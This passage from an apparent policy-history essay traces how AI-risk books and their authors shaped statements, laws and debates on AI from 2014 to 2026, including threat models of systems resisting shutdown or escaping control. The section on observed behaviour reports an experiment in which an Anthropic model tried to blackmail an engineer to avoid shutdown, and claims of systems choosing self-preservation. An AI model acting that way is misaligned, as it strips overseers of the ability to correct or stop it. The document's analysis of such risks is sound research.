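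Tegmark and Russell both founded their institutions before they wrote their books. Tegmark started the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014 with four others, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. As Tegmark tells it, about thirty people met at his house that March and agreed that their first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The newspaper article by Hawking and his co-authors came out of that meeting. *The New York Times* and many other American papers turned it down before the *Huffington Post* put it at the top of its front page.

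In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers to a beach resort in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept reporters out, charged nothing and picked the least alarming title they could think of. Bostrom, Russell, Vinge, Hassabis and Sutskever attended, as did the business writers Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Agrawal. Musk pledged money for safety research at the meeting, and *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the amount as $10 million. More than eight thousand people later signed the open letter that came out of the meeting, which asked the field to aim for beneficial intelligence, not just more of it. Tegmark says he wrote *Life 3.0* because he left Puerto Rico convinced that the conversation should not be limited to AI researchers, so his book grew out of the institute's work.

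Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley also predates his book. It opened in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, three years before *Human Compatible*. But he repeated parts of the book in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He put the value of general AI at $14 quadrillion or more, rounding up the book's figure of $13,500 trillion. He recalled Turing's warning of 1951 and compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens, a comparison also made in the book. Among other rules, he asked for an off-switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Congress passed no such law that year.

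Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford had submitted its case study on the book's influence under philosophy, so the university was claiming credit for the institute at about the time the faculty stopped it from growing. Some of the institute's people had already moved to more influential organisations. Allan Dafoe went to DeepMind, and the governance centre he had led became a separate organisation. Miles Brundage went to OpenAI and in 2020 led a report that recommended stronger outside audits and incident reporting. Former colleagues from the institute contributed to the report, and OpenAI said it would adopt several of its recommendations.

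The admirer who came closest to power was probably Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, which he posted for friends, he called it "terrifying" that a cautious project is unlikely to win a race to build a superintelligent machine, and thought "move fast and break things" a bad motto for anything so powerful. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of its AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. But he had also invested in AI companies for years, and in April 2023 he had written in the *Financial Times* about the race to "God-like AI", so the book is at most one of several things that led him to the post.

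### The documents of 2023 to 2026

By 2023 statements about advanced AI were coming out every few months, and the table compares seven of them with the books.

| Document | Closest point to the books | What its writers relied on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023 | Fear of nonhuman minds that replace people | A footnote listing three of the four warning books, among other works | Cited |
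| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Ranks extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war | The standing of its signatories, Russell and Tegmark among them | Present |
| UK paper on future risks, October 2023 | A system that pursues its goal and avoids being switched off | More than 50 experts, and research papers | Similar |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Worry about "control" and "alignment" | Negotiation among governments | Similar |
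| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A duty to be able to shut a model down | The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor | Similar |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until people know how to control it | Tegmark's institute, which organised it | Present |
| Lords debate, January 2026 | Russell's out-of-office reply | Company heads, scientists and a campaign group | Cited |

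The pause letter, which no laboratory heeded, has the clearest citation of the books, but Tegmark's institute wrote it, so he was partly citing himself. Its first footnote also lists a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter. A citation therefore doesn't prove that a work influenced the letter or that its writers agreed with it.

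The extinction statement, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, spread much further. It is a single sentence of 22 words and gives no reason why AI might cause extinction, so people who disagreed about the reason could easily sign it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech the following month. Politicians who wanted an authority for the fear of extinction could now quote a sentence with Nobel-level signatories instead of a book.

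Sunak's officials had prepared a longer treatment, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The White House had set such fears aside in 2016, but the British officials now wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, while adding that many experts thought it very unlikely. They described three routes to disaster:

- **Misalignment.** A system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction.
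- **A single point of failure.** One company gains a technical edge, its model comes to control several key systems, and they fail.
- **Overreliance.** People hand over more and more until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't understand.

The first is Bostrom's story without the paperclips. The second begins like Tegmark's story of the Omegas but ends in an accident, whereas the Omegas succeed. The third closely resembles the passage that frightened Bill Joy in 1998, long before any of the books. The officials cited none of the popular books in their 189 references, and they cited Bostrom only for his surveys of experts. But they did cite *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell helped write, and Orseau and Armstrong's paper on robots that don't learn to resist interruption. They also thanked Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Nick Jennings and Michael Wooldridge, who had both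 played down general AI to Parliament a few years earlier.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Bostrom and Russell had done much to spread the technical terms "control" and "alignment", but by 2023 every large AI company used them too, so the wording does not show where the diplomats got them. European lawmakers later used almost the same phrase in the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

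SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against mass casualties and similar harms, and to be able to shut their models down. The shutdown rule recalls Russell's robot, although factories had emergency stops long before people worried about superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. It counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which is probably the closest American law has come to recognizing the takeover argument.

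The October 2025 statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows also puts safety before development, and "superintelligence" is the title of his book. The call for a ban is new, however, since most of the warning books had asked for research. By 2026 Bostrom was recommending speed and perhaps a short pause, so the demand doesn't follow simply from his book.

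Three months later Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the debate in the House of Lords by asking the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. None of the thirteen speakers listed in Hansard (2026), the official record, mentioned a book from the 2010s. Fairfax traced his interest to *The Silicon Idol*, a 1984 book by an Oxford astrophysicist. He also recommended the film *Ex Machina* and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech. Four speakers quoted people at Anthropic. Lady Foster explained that developers grow modern systems rather than build them piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares had made this point the previous autumn, but others had made it before them.

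The only clear trace of the books is in the speech by Lord Clement-Jones. He described Russell's control problem, "how to maintain power over entities more powerful than us", and repeated the comparison between Turing's warning and the out-of-office reply in the form Russell had used in the Senate. Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords committee that played down such fears in 2018.

### Why officials listened after 2022

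The argument had barely changed between those two dates, so something else must explain why politicians took it more seriously. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, think AI became a thoroughly political issue after that release, and the opinion polls jumped at the same time.

Hinton had met Bostrom and heard the argument about machine takeover years before he acted on it. *The New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of Bostrom describes a meeting in London where Hinton predicted that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he then went on with the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, explaining that he no longer thought machines smarter than people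 were 30 to 50 years away or more. It took seeing what language models could do to make him act.

A chatbot on its own brings to mind cheating students and lost jobs more readily than hidden goals or machines that resist being switched off. People who feared those last two things after 2022 were interpreting ChatGPT with ideas that the books, papers and online forums had spread. This seems the most plausible way for the books to have influenced policy, but nobody has measured it, and it would be very hard to separate the books' influence from that of the forums.

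Observed AI behaviour mattered more over time. According to Hansard, Lord Goldsmith cited an experiment in the Lords in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would be shut down, and Clement-Jones cited Bengio on systems that chose their own preservation over human safety. With such examples, a politician doesn't need Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching robot. But researchers ran such tests partly because Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had predicted that machines would resist shutdown.

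Lobbying and donations are the remaining explanation. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Tegmark's institute had received cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In the Lords, Lady Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Money of this kind surely helps an idea get attention, but its influence is not wholly separate from that of the books, because Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject came partly from Bostrom.

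Access to political leaders achieved little before the technology arrived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's claim that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI. If he did, the books' richest advocate made their case to the president, and the White House still concluded the following year that it should change almost nothing.

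### Did the framing capture policy?

Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and distracting regulators from present harms. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support, frequent descriptions of AI as if it were a person, and little discussion of infrastructure, the power of large companies or politics. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, and Pueyo had already made it about the superintelligence books. But Bareis and colleagues looked only at academic articles, so their review shows what scholars wrote and doesn't test whether the story influenced any government.

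Their political examples are uneven. Von der Leyen repeated the warning, but SB 1047 failed. They also claim that fear of existential risk reached the centre of American policy through Musk's alliance with Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The evidence suggests the opposite. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in his first week back in office, Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Andreessen had listed "existential risk" among the enemies in his 2023 manifesto.

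Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make a subtler case, based on 31 prominent texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They counted 13 enthusiasts, 10 "catastrophists", 5 critics and 3 texts with mixed views. They argue that such talk hides the people who build the machines by crediting the machines with agency, and that it makes the future sound so close and certain that voters have little left to decide. Both criticisms would fit Barrat's Busy Child, which escapes within days of its creation. They fit Tegmark less well, since he asks readers to choose among a dozen futures. A ban on superintelligence until the public supports it also gives voters more to decide.

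Others complain that governments still neglect the danger. Goldsmith told the Lords that governments were "miles behind", and several speakers pointed out that Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and not delivered them. In February 2025 the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Clement-Jones thought confused two different things. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. He said Britain would spend up to £15 million on research into keeping advanced AI under control and around £500 million on a unit to support British AI companies. The second figure is about 33 times the first, though this doesn't count the institute's own budget. The gap suggests that fear of takeover has not captured the British government, and the fear seems to have influenced speeches and preambles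 much more than budgets.

Lady Kidron took neither side. She warned against depending on a few foreign companies, and argued that AI will evade control "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible". Her worry is closer to Tegmark's Omegas than to the Busy Child, but she didn't need a book to reach it, because she had the example of a £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir that week.

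### Two speeches in November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His demand has no particular connection with the books. By his own account, the warning reached him from the industry and from statements like the one on extinction. When he first took up the subject, in June 2023, he said the loudest alarm came from AI's developers and mentioned the scientists who had compared the danger to nuclear war.

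A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the old argument. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reports that he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This is the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965, which all the warning books retell. By 2026, though, AI companies were describing how much of their own research they had handed to AI, so a speechwriter could have found the idea in the news, and the link counts only as "similar".

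Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), he indicated that these international principles should come before any domestic AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.
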